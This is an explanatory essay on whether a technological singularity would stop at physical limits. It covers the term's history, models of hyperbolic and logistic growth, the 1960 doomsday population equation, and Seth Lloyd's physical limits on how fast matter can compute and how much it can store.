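# Whether the technological singularity is an endpoint set by physical limits, and what saturated technology would mean

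## What is a technological singularity, and how could it be an endpoint?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological progress becomes so fast that human affairs change fundamentally. In most accounts, it starts when artificial intelligence (AI) becomes good enough at designing machines to speed up its own improvement, and each round of improvement makes the next one quicker.

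A technological singularity is popularly pictured as technological progress that gets faster and faster, with no stated end. Physics appears to limit how fast a piece of matter can compute, how little heat a computation can give off and how much matter anyone can ever reach. If those limits hold, a civilisation going through a singularity should reach them sooner than one whose technology improves slowly. Its technology would then stop improving, because nothing better would be possible.

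### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or a formula stops making sense, as 1/x does when x is zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in 1958, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about how ever faster progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it would build a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) connected the word "singularity" with this mechanism for faster progress in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years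 and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

These are different claims. Von Neumann, as Vinge pointed out, seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman minds. But none of the three men claimed that progress has no ceiling. Vinge liked the word "singularity" because in general relativity it marks a place where a smooth, simple model fails and something more complicated has to replace it. In 1998 he conceded that the name's greatest weakness was probably its suggestion of something going infinite, which he said he had certainly not meant.

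### Nine meanings, two of which concern the end

By 2010 the word had picked up so many senses that Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, set out to list them. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine:

- accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it
- self-improving technology: better technology makes it quicker to develop still better technology
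- intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop
- emergence of superintelligence: something smarter than humans comes to exist
- prediction horizon: change becomes so rapid, or the new minds so superior, that people today cannot foresee what follows
- phase transition: the world shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which artificial minds succeed humanity
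- complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis forces a change
- inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it turns from speeding up to slowing down
- infinite progress: the rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite within a finite time

Many writers mix several of these nine definitions. Most of the definitions leave open whether progress has a ceiling, but "inflexion point" implies that it does and "infinite progress" implies that it doesn't.

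Almost nobody defends infinite progress. In 2010, Sandberg noted that "few, if any" people find it plausible. He named only one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted an infinite store of information at the final moment of a collapsing universe. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build better AI systems, uses equations that go to infinity, but its author is unsure whether anyone in the field expects the real quantity to do so. The usual view is that such an equation can fit part of the real curve well but fails before the point where it becomes infinite.

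The infinity comes from simple arithmetic. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) retells an argument that goes back to the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which he calls the "speed explosion". Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The programs now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only four years in total.

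That argument assumes that another doubling is always possible. Suppose instead that physics allows exactly a hundred doublings. The early steps go as before, and in slightly under four years the designers have a computer about 10<sup>30</sup> times faster than their first. After that, computers get no faster. The run-up looks the same in both cases, so anyone living through it would have trouble telling whether the doublings had a limit.

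Sandberg traced the inflexion-point sense to the Extropians, a movement of technology enthusiasts, and to the forecaster Theodore Modis. He suggested that if the universe is only finitely complex, it holds a finite number of useful facts, and the more of them people know, the harder the rest are to find. Knowledge would then grow almost exponentially at first and later level off below an upper limit. The singularity would be a "historically very brief" passage from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one. Sandberg thought it less obvious that culture or pure value has an upper limit, and other forms of value might still grow after knowledge had stopped.

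The inflexion point is the moment of fastest growth, partway up the curve, so calling it an endpoint is slightly misleading. Growth ends later, when the curve flattens. People living through the inflexion point would see the most rapid progress in history and would not notice anything ending.

### The S-shaped future in 1998

The idea that a singularity levels off was already circulating among enthusiasts in 1998, and did not begin as an objection from sceptics. That year the economist Robin Hanson organised a written symposium on Vinge's concept of the singularity. Hanson records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people and 13 sent comments. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list that September.

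One of the 13 was the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who passed on an earlier, shorter list of Sandberg's with three versions of the singularity. In the "Transcension", people change into something more than human. At the inflexion point, progress follows an S-curve and begins to slow. The prediction horizon is the date after which the world becomes too strange to understand in advance. Another contributor, Peter McCluskey, thought the singularity idea useful because it moves people from straight-line thinking towards an "S-shaped expectation of the future". He objected to the name because its mathematical overtones encourage apocalyptically minded people to replace the S with a vertical rise.

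Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of others, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. Although this resembles McCluskey's point, More's argument was about speed, and he left open how far technology could eventually advance. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford addressed limits more directly. He observed that any singularity in an equation disappears once one adds a simple term for resistance, and that there is always some resistance. He added that whoever went through the transition would still have to obey the laws of the universe and would not travel faster than light.

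Vinge agreed with Benford that nothing has to become infinite, but he suggested that some of what people now regard as immutable barriers may turn out to be misconceptions. Broderick, who agreed with them about nearly everything else, went further and wrote that there might be no limits to what people could discover and do after the singularity.

### Two positions and their names

The *strong singularity hypothesis* is the claim that technological progress keeps accelerating and meets no limit that matters. The *endpoint view* is the claim that the acceleration is real but ends at physical limits, so a singularity is a rapid rise to a final level of technology. Neither name is standard. Philosophers often use "the singularity hypothesis" for a claim that does not address limits. Thorstad, a critic, takes it to be the claim that artificial agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more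 intelligent than their makers and cause a fundamental break in human history.

Someone can believe in an intelligence explosion without accepting the strong hypothesis. Chalmers, who gives one of the most careful defences of an intelligence explosion, separates a loose sense of "singularity", meaning ever faster change with unpredictable results, from a very strict sense in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He uses the word in a sense between these two, which requires Good's feedback loop but not infinite speed or intelligence. He writes that if relativity and quantum mechanics are correct, the loop cannot run for ever, but it might push speed and intelligence "to the limits of what is physically possible", which is very nearly the endpoint view.

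Chalmers's argument allows for limits on intelligence because it requires only a finite number of steps. He defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. If a hundred improvements of a certain size are enough to get there, the argument doesn't depend on whether a thousandth is possible. A ceiling would weaken the argument only if it were close to the human level. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely, since it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had only recently reached the upper limit of intelligence. This seems right, but it leaves open how far above us the ceiling is.

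Recent public use of the word is looser still. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that we are now in the singularity, which made headlines such as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Elon Musk said the same that month, while in May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity only in the foothills. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, observed that they were using the same vocabulary for different positions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of them had defined the term. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lectured to economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, thinks it evident that we are in the early stages of the singularity,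 and points to AI systems that have begun to work at the frontier of science. These claims are all about the current pace of change, and are compatible with either view about whether the singularity is an endpoint.

### Why distance is not much of a defence

The words "no limit that matters" allow a moderate version of the strong hypothesis, in which limits exist but are so far away that nobody ever needs to think about them. Whether this is plausible depends on how far away the limits are and how quickly progress approaches them. Discussing either requires two terms.

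An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so something a million times larger is six orders of magnitude larger. A quantity undergoes *exponential growth* when it grows in proportion to its present size, as an animal population does when it has plenty of food. It doubles at regular intervals, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, or roughly three orders of magnitude.

A limit thirty orders of magnitude away is only about a hundred doublings away. Steady exponential growth would reach it in a century at one doubling a year, or in a little over eight years at one doubling a month. If the doublings came faster and faster, it would take even less time. This creates some tension within the moderate version, because the faster its supporters expect progress to be, the sooner the limits start to matter.

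Computing is usually measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. A FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a format that can represent both very large and very small values. FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP per second measures speed, and the two are easy to confuse. A machine that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second does about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day.

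### Ways for progress to stop

*Saturation* means that technology has stopped improving because it is close to what physics allows, while *stagnation* means that it has stopped well below that level. Both appear as a flat curve on a graph of progress, so the only way to tell them apart is to work out where the physical limit is and compare the level of technology with it.

Vinge's 1993 essay described stagnation as what a world without a singularity might look like. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. People would have very powerful machines but no way to improve them further. He thought this would look like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress. In 1998 Vinge suggested another possible cause of stagnation, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", without claiming it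 was true. The best achievable software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that every tenfold gain in hardware would produce the same small improvement. He also mentioned his own stories in which technical progress "saturates" within a few hundred years, but "stagnation" is the better word because the obstacle in them is that nobody manages to create superhuman intelligence.

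*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several ceilings at which progress could stall. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network far worse than the best possible algorithm. AI systems may lack the data to learn certain skills, or the first system in the chain may have a flaw that its successors cannot remove. A halt at any of these points would be stagnation, which a new material or idea might end. The paper also lists a limit on intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could still lose a game in which its opponent started with a large enough advantage.

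A limit on how good technology can be is separate from a limit on how much of it anyone can build. No inventor could improve the efficiency of a lamp that turned all of its electricity into visible light, but a factory could still make more such lamps. A civilisation with perfect computers would start with the matter and energy of only one solar system, and could build more computers by expanding into its galaxy of some 200 billion stars.

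A civilisation could spread through space, but it could not keep growing exponentially for long. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach after a time *t* is at most 4π*c*³*t*³/3, where *c* is the speed of light. Sandberg uses this formula to show that even a civilisation that colonises space must eventually slow down. Growth is fast at first, but each doubling of the volume takes longer than the last, because the total time elapsed has to rise by about 26 per cent. After a thousand years of expansion at the speed of light, the next doubling would take about 260 years, and after a million years it would take about 260,000.

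## What happens to accelerating growth when there is an upper limit?

Whether accelerating growth becomes infinite on a definite date, or just keeps getting larger, depends on one exponent. Let *X* stand for whatever is growing, such as knowledge, population or computing speed, and let *X*′ be its rate of growth at a given moment. Many of the models that Sandberg collected behave like the equation

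*X*′ = *gX*<sup>φ</sup>

where *g* is a constant that sets the pace and φ (phi) measures how strongly *X* feeds back into its own growth.

### Three kinds of growth

If φ is below 1, *X* grows forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With φ = ½, for example, the square root of *X* increases linearly, and each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. A quantity *X* that starts at *X*<sub>0</sub> reaches *X*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*gt*</sup> after *t* years and doubles every (ln 2)/*g* years. At 7 per cent a year, it doubles roughly every ten years, however large it has become.

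If φ is above 1, *X* becomes infinite at a finite date, which is called a *finite-time singularity*. The case φ = 2 is the easiest to work out, and the trick is to follow 1/*X* instead of *X*. Calculus gives the rate of change of 1/*X* as −*X*′/*X*², and since *X*′ = *gX*², this is just −*g*. So 1/*X* falls in a straight line from 1/*X*<sub>0</sub> and hits zero at

*t*\* = 1/(*gX*<sub>0</sub>)

at which point *X* is infinite. Until then, *X* = *X*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *t*/*t*\*). This curve is a hyperbola, so growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. A quantity that starts out growing at 10 per cent a year becomes infinite after ten years if φ = 2. With the same start and φ = 1, it would have grown less than threefold by then.

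Growth reaches infinity at a finite date for any exponent φ above 1, not only for φ = 2. The blow-up date is 1/[(φ − 1)*gX*<sub>0</sub><sup>φ−1</sup>], so the same quantity with φ = 1.1 would take a hundred years to become infinite. Some growth laws blow up even though they exceed simple proportion only by a factor that grows more slowly than any positive power of *X*. In Sandberg's examples, *X*′ = *X*(1 + log *X*) stays finite at every date, while *X*′ = *X*(1 + log² *X*) does not. No plausible set of historical data could distinguish the two.

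Some economists reject any φ above 1 because it implies infinite knowledge in finite time, which they consider impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too strict a standard for a model.

### Where an exponent of two comes from

The standard source is a model of population that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. Its main idea is that more people have more ideas, and that better technology feeds more people. Kremer made three assumptions:

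- Technology *A* improves in proportion to the number of people *L* and to the technology they already have, so *A*′ = *BLA*, where *B* is a constant.
- Output is proportional to (*AL*)<sup>1−α</sup>, with α between 0 and 1, so doubling the workforce less than doubles the harvest.
- Output per person stays at subsistence level, because any surplus goes into raising more children.

The last two assumptions make *L* proportional to *A*<sup>(1−α)/α</sup>. The percentage growth rate of population is then (1 − α)/α times that of technology, which is *BL* by the first assumption. Hence

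*L*′ = [*B*(1 − α)/α] *L*²

and φ = 2. Kremer checked this against history and found that the growth rate of population had indeed been roughly proportional to its size. The argument depends heavily on the third assumption, since the loop works only while better technology turns into more people.

Ray Solomonoff had earlier modeled a similar loop with AI systems in place of babies. In his model, a fixed yearly budget buys AI systems that do computer science, and the price of computing falls faster as the number of computer scientists, human or artificial, grows. This also gives φ = 2. If the price of computing halves every four years at first, and the budget initially buys the equivalent of the entire existing research community each year, the blow-up comes after four to five years. A budget a hundred times smaller delays it only to between 21 and 22 years.

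### Adding a limit

The simplest way to put a ceiling on exponential growth is the logistic equation,

*X*′ = *rX*(1 − *X*/*K*)

where *K* is the limit and *r* is the initial growth rate. While *X* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As *X* approaches *K*, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The inflexion point comes at exactly half of *K*. If *K* is a million times the starting value, *X* reaches half of it after about 19.9 doubling times, against 18.9 for an exponential with no limit.

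The same bracket works for hyperbolic growth:

*X*′ = *gX*²(1 − *X*/*K*)

With any finite *K*, however large, *X* can no longer become infinite or even pass *K*, because its growth rate falls to zero at *K*. But the limit barely changes the timing. With *K* again a million times *X*<sub>0</sub>, *X* reaches half its limit at 1.000012 *t*\*, about 0.001 per cent later than it would become infinite under the unlimited equation.

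If *t*\* is four years, *X* reaches half of *K* about 25 minutes after the unlimited curve would have become infinite, and 99 per cent of *K* some 12 minutes later. The climb from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of *K* takes less than four hours. Making *K* a thousand times larger would hardly change the timing, since *X* would reach half of the new limit a couple of seconds after the blow-up date. Under exponential growth, the same increase would delay reaching that point by ten doubling times.

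The equation is wrong to predict infinite growth, but the date it gives is still nearly right. This is a bigger problem for the moderate version of the strong singularity hypothesis than exponential growth is, because moving the limit further away barely delays when we reach it.

The equation also shows why nobody can estimate *K* from the early part of the curve. At any moment, the limit lowers the growth rate by a fraction *X*/*K*. If the limit is a million times the starting value, this reduction is about 0.1 per cent after ten doublings, far too small to notice in any real record of technology or population. Someone able to measure the growth rate to within 1 per cent would first detect the limit about three hours before the blow-up date. A good fit to past data is therefore no evidence against a limit, or about where it is.

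### Doublings too short to happen

A growth curve that rises almost entirely in one afternoon is hard to take literally. The speed explosion Chalmers described is hyperbolic growth with *t*\* = 4 years, because in both cases each doubling takes half the remaining time.

The 35th doubling in this series would take about 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 1,100 kilometres in that time, so a research group spread across a continent couldn't send a message from one end to the other before the doubling ended. The hundredth doubling would take 10<sup>−22</sup> seconds, in which light travels about the width of two gold nuclei. Putting all the designers inside one small machine would shorten the message delays enough for a while, but making the new hardware would still take time.

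The schedule can fail long before growth reaches the physical limit. Suppose that physics allows a hundred doublings but each new generation of computers takes at least a month. The first five doublings follow the schedule and take nearly four years. The other 95 take a month each, so the whole process lasts a little under twelve years. A minimum doubling time turns hyperbolic growth into exponential growth, which continues until it reaches the limit.

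### Friday 13 November 2026

One blow-up date has now come and gone. In 1960 three researchers in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois applied an equation of this kind to the human race. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, first considered the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Flies that share a bottle compete for food, so each extra fly slows the growth of the rest. They suspected that people are different, because people communicate and form coalitions, and a larger coalition may be better at overcoming natural obstacles. They therefore let the growth rate per head rise with population, and used 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, to find out how steeply. The result was

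*N* = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. This corresponds to φ of about 2.01, very close to the value that Kremer derived 33 years later. The typical gap between the estimates and the curve was about 7 per cent, and the margin of error on the blow-up date was five and a half years either way. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November. The exact day was a joke, according to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

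Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They argued that because technology had always kept up with population, our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They proposed halving the birth rate. Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026*, 2026). The three replied by defending their equations.

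For three decades they looked better than their critics. As late as 1987, Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In SciTechDaily, the historian Alan MacEachern dates the failure to around 1993. Other sources put it earlier, with Sandberg giving 1970 and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) giving the late 1970s.

Most of this disagreement disappears once one separates the growth rate from the size of the population. The real growth rate peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula gives only about 1.6 per cent for that year, so population was growing faster than the curve. To stay on the curve, growth had to keep speeding up, to 2.9 per cent by 1993. Instead, it slowed to about half that. The real growth rate fell below the formula's in the 1970s,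 but population was by then more than 10 per cent above the curve and did not drop below it until the early 1990s. Anyone watching only the total would have seen it fall behind the formula about thirty years after growth had begun to slow.

About 8.3 billion people were alive on the day the formula predicted an infinite population, going by the figure in TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The formula had given 131 billion for 2025, according to NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026). The growth rate it predicted had also become biologically impossible. The doubling time on the curve is about half the time remaining before that day, so from spring 2025 onwards the population would have had to double in less than the length of a pregnancy.

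The physicist Sergei Kapitza had already modified the equation in this way by adding a characteristic human lifetime of 42 years, which stops growth from happening on any shorter timescale. *Will the Population of Humanity in the Future be Stabilized?* gives the resulting formula, in which population levels off at about 14 billion instead of becoming infinite. That figure may be too high, since the United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

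Population left the curve because the birth rate fell. IBTimes UK lists easier access to contraception, women's education and employment, and the move to cities among the causes. None of these is a shortage of food or space. In Kremer's terms, the third assumption had failed, because people were getting richer and spending the surplus on things other than more children. The birth rate is now just under half its 1960 level, which is almost exactly the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had recommended.

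In retrospectives this November, experts mostly treated the paper as a joke with a serious point. UDN's *科學家曾算出「世界末日」就在今天 人口爆炸預言徹底失準* (2026) reports the economist Javier Birchenall's view that the paper's authors probably did not believe the world would end, and wanted to show how startling the growth was. The demographer Peter McDonald warned that fertility forecasts more than ten years ahead are very unreliable.

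The episode only partly supports the endpoint view. It shows that a curve can fit two thousand years of data without indicating what will end the trend. But a physical limit was not what stopped population growth from accelerating, so the closest parallel in technology would be stagnation rather than saturation.

It is also possible that the loop is only interrupted. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argued that a singularity had been on course for the 2020s and that slower population growth cancelled it, because the supply of new researchers no longer kept pace with wealth. AI might restore the loop by turning money directly into researchers, as in Solomonoff's model. This is speculative, as Alexander admitted, but hyperbolic growth needs something that multiplies as fast as technology allows, and machines can be copied much faster than people can be raised.

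### Can new technologies keep replacing exhausted ones?

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil accepts that any one technology follows an S-shaped curve. But he argues, in his *law of accelerating returns*, that when a method such as shrinking transistors reaches its limit, a new one takes over and exponential growth continues. In his view, overall progress is a chain of S-curves, each starting higher than the last.

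Kurzweil also put this into equations. World knowledge *W* speeds up computing, and computing adds to knowledge, so *W* grows at a rate proportional to itself, which alone would give ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then assumed that spending on computers also rises exponentially, at a rate *n*, which makes *W*′ = *cW*e<sup>*nt*</sup>. The solution is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. It grows faster than any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. Sandberg asks why spending should grow at a fixed rate regardless of how much people know. If knowledge also made the economy grow faster, the equations would give a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil resisted that step, partly because infinite information seemed unlikely.

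Sandberg describes a model of cities in which growth follows a chain of S-curves. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, so their growth can be faster than exponential until resources run short. A new innovation then resets the limits and growth starts again. But each cycle begins with a larger city that runs through its resources sooner, so the next innovation has to come after a shorter interval. The chain of new technologies therefore only postpones the blow-up problem, because innovations would eventually have to arrive infinitely often.

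The forecaster Theodore Modis used much the same evidence as Kurzweil but reached the opposite conclusion. He collected lists of turning points in the history of life and civilisation and estimated how much complexity each added. The best fit was a single logistic curve, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil re-plotted the data and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. Modis then attacked Kurzweil's methods and the independence of the data. Neither result deserves much confidence, because the choice of turning points is largely subjective. Growth on a logistic curve also accelerates until the midpoint, so the record so far would show acceleration on either account.

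The computer scientist Nick Szabo argues from physics, without fitting any data, that every curve that looks exponential must eventually level off into an S-shape. Known physics limits what each particle can do, and the number of particles within reach can grow at most with the cube of time. Particular abilities such as arithmetic and typesetting have had their own bursts of explosive growth, and Szabo expects AI to bring more such bursts, each of which will level off. This is a better argument for an upper limit than Modis's because it covers technologies that nobody has invented yet. Even a new kind of computer that escaped the limits of silicon would be subject to the limits that apply to all matter. Szabo allows one exception, the discovery of new physics. However, the argument doesn't establish when growth will level off, and it is consistent with growth ending next year or continuing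 for another thirty orders of magnitude.

In 2001, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who study crashes and other sudden breaks in complex systems, fitted population, economic output and financial data to curves that become infinite at a finite date, with oscillations that speed up as the date approaches. They wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", and did not expect anything to become infinite. The equations for a material under stress can likewise give an infinite value at the moment it breaks. They thought that no innovation of the familiar kind could prevent the change, because a steady supply of innovations was already part of what produced the curve. This directly challenges Kurzweil, who thinks the next innovation keeps the curve going.

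The population record fits their reading fairly well. Growth changed regime quietly, about sixty years before the date in the formula. A critical date obtained this way is at best a latest date for the change, and we can't predict from it what comes after, because levelling off, collapse and a switch to a new kind of growth are all compatible with the same fit.

### Does a limit on power rule out a blow-up?

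Data centres run on limited electricity, and it is tempting to conclude that this is enough to prevent a singularity. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, set out to prove when it is. They write *I* for the capability of an AI system and bound its growth by a product:

*I*′ ≤ Φ(*I*) × *s*(*t*)

The first factor, Φ(*I*), is the feedback, meaning how much more a capable system gains from the same amount of processing than a less capable one. The second factor, *s*(*t*), is the rate at which the hardware can do useful information processing. Power, input-output bandwidth and memory bandwidth each set a ceiling on this rate, and the lowest ceiling is the limit. The power ceiling is based on the Landauer limit, the least heat released when a computer erases one bit. A fixed power supply allows only so many erasures a second, and the ceiling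 is that number multiplied by a constant, the most capability that one erased bit can yield.

The theorem requires that the processing rate be bounded and that Φ grow no faster than roughly in proportion to *I*. Precisely, the area under the graph of 1/Φ, from the present level of capability to infinity, must be infinite. Getting from one level to another takes at least as long as the area under the graph between them divided by the highest processing rate, so if the area out to infinity is infinite, the time is too. Φ = *I* meets the condition, but Φ = *I*<sup>1.1</sup> grows too fast.

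The second condition matters more than the first, because without it capability could become infinite in a finite time even on a fixed supply of power. If Φ = *I*² and the processing rate is constant, the bound allows *I*′ = *sI*², which is the hyperbolic equation with *s* in place of *g*. Halving the power would only double the time until capability became infinite. Even when both conditions hold, the theorem does not set an upper limit on capability, since it permits exponential growth for ever if Φ = *I*.

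The constant for capability per erased bit is supposed to be a maximum, but the model multiplies it by Φ(*I*), which can rise without limit. If there were a fixed maximum, Φ would also have to be constant, and bounded power would allow only linear growth. If there is no maximum, counting erased bits does not cap progress. The step also assumes that computing has to erase bits, which reversible computers could largely avoid, although the bandwidth ceilings would still apply to them.

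One of Jafari and colleagues' worked cases contradicts the equations that lead up to it. In it, investment grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at a finite date, and computing grows with it. They conclude that capability stays finite as long as φ, which they call *p*, is no more than 1. But they have just shown that the total processing available before that date is infinite, and with *p* = 1 the logarithm of capability rises at least as fast as that total. Capability therefore becomes infinite on the same date as investment. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires bounded processing.

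Jafari and colleagues also propose estimating *p* from benchmark results and treating a value above 1 as a practical warning sign. The estimate depends on where the scale starts. A score that grows exactly exponentially from 1 has *p* = 1. Adding one point to every score gives the same process *p* = 2 at the start, which would look like the beginning of a runaway.

Their measure of capability also cannot become infinite, even with unlimited power and bandwidth, because they define it by how far a system's error on a set of tasks has fallen towards the lowest possible error. A system whose error is twice the minimum on every task can gain at most ln 2, or about 0.69 units.

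## How fast can a piece of matter compute, and how much can it store?

The growth equations take the upper limit *K* as given, but for computers it can be calculated from physics. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the limits for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, whatever its design. He found that this "ultimate laptop" could perform at most 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second on about 10<sup>31</sup> bits. An operation here is one elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1, and a single floating-point operation (FLOP) takes thousands of them.

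### Energy limits speed

To flip a bit, a computer has to move from one physical state to another that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the first. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that this takes at least *h*/4*E*, where *E* is the system's average energy above the lowest level it can reach and *h* is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds.

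The proof is short. In quantum mechanics, a changing system is a mixture of components, each with a definite energy. Each component behaves like a clock hand that turns *E<sub>n</sub>*/*h* times a second, where *E<sub>n</sub>* is its energy, so a component with zero energy stands still. All the hands start out pointing the same way. The system has reached a distinguishable state when the hands, weighted by each component's share *p<sub>n</sub>* of the mixture, cancel out. This means that two sums must both be zero: the sum of *p<sub>n</sub>* cos *x<sub>n</sub>* and the sum of *p<sub>n</sub>* sin *x<sub>n</sub>*, where *x<sub>n</sub>* = 2π*E<sub>n</sub>t*/*h* is the angle each hand has turned through. For any positive *x*, cos *x* is at least 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). Adding this up over all the components gives

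cosine sum ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h* − (2/π) × sine sum

When both sums are zero, 4*Et*/*h* must be at least 1, so *t* is at least *h*/(4*E*). An equal mixture of zero energy and energy 2*E* reaches this minimum, because the moving hand cancels the still one after half a turn.

A logic gate with energy *E* can therefore flip a bit at most 4*E*/*h* times a second, which Lloyd writes as 2*E*/πħ, where ħ is *h*/2π. One joule allows about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> flips a second. A system that runs through a long series of different states, instead of flipping back and forth between two, can change state only half as often, so Margolus and Levitin give 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations per second for each joule.

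Lloyd then supposed that the laptop could use all the energy in its mass for computation. By *E* = *mc*², one kilogram contains 9.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases. Multiplying by 4/*h* gives 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second.

Running operations in parallel doesn't raise this total. If a million gates split the energy equally, each gets a millionth of it and runs a million times slower. Adding processors speeds up a present-day computer because each new processor adds energy.

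The theorem's limit is attainable on a small scale. Lloyd points out that quantum computers that store bits on atomic nuclei already flip them as fast as the energy of the flipping force allows. But that energy is a tiny part of the machine's mass, and the rest is very hard to release. Margolus and Levitin note that *E* has to be measured from the lowest energy level the system can reach. Protons and neutrons hold nearly all the energy of ordinary matter, and no known process destroys them without antimatter. Lloyd got round this by allowing tiny black holes to form and evaporate inside the computer. Without such a process, the best fuel would be hydrogen that fuses all the way to iron. It releases less than 1 per cent of its mass as energy, so the speed limit would fall about a hundredfold.

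### Entropy limits memory

A system that can be in *N* distinguishable states can store log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. For example, eight on-off switches have 256 possible settings, so they can store eight bits. Entropy, a measure of disorder, is also a logarithm of the number of states an object can be in. The maximum number of bits a computer can store is therefore its maximum entropy divided by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant.

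Calculating the exact maximum information that one kilogram of matter can store in one litre would require a complete theory of particles and gravity. Lloyd estimated it by treating all the matter's energy, *E*, as light in thermal equilibrium, much as cosmologists treat the early universe. The light would have a temperature *T* of about 590 million kelvin. Its entropy is 4*E*/3*T*, or 2.04 × 10<sup>8</sup> joules per kelvin, which is equivalent to 2.13 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits. Other kinds of particle would add little, because the total grows only with the fourth root of the number of kinds.

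Lloyd conceded that this laptop's memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. The laptop would also have to radiate faulty bits through its surface. It would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong, and even at that error rate it would give off slightly more power than the Sun.

Lloyd also described a less extreme computer made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons flipped each bit 10<sup>15</sup> times a second, the computer would perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second.

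### Squeezing a computer until it becomes a black hole

At full speed, each bit in the one-litre laptop flips about 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> times a second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the laptop's ten centimetres, so a bit flips more than eight billion times before a signal can arrive from the other side. The laptop would therefore act as many nearly independent computers, excellent at jobs that split into separate parts but much worse at serial jobs, in which each step needs the result of the one before.

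Compressing the laptop helps with serial jobs because signals have less far to travel. Its energy and total operations per second stay the same, but its memory shrinks with the fourth root of its volume, as long as its contents behave like thermal radiation. Squeezing it to a ten-thousandth of its volume would leave a tenth of the memory. Each remaining bit would flip ten times as often, and signals would cross the machine in about a twentieth of the time.

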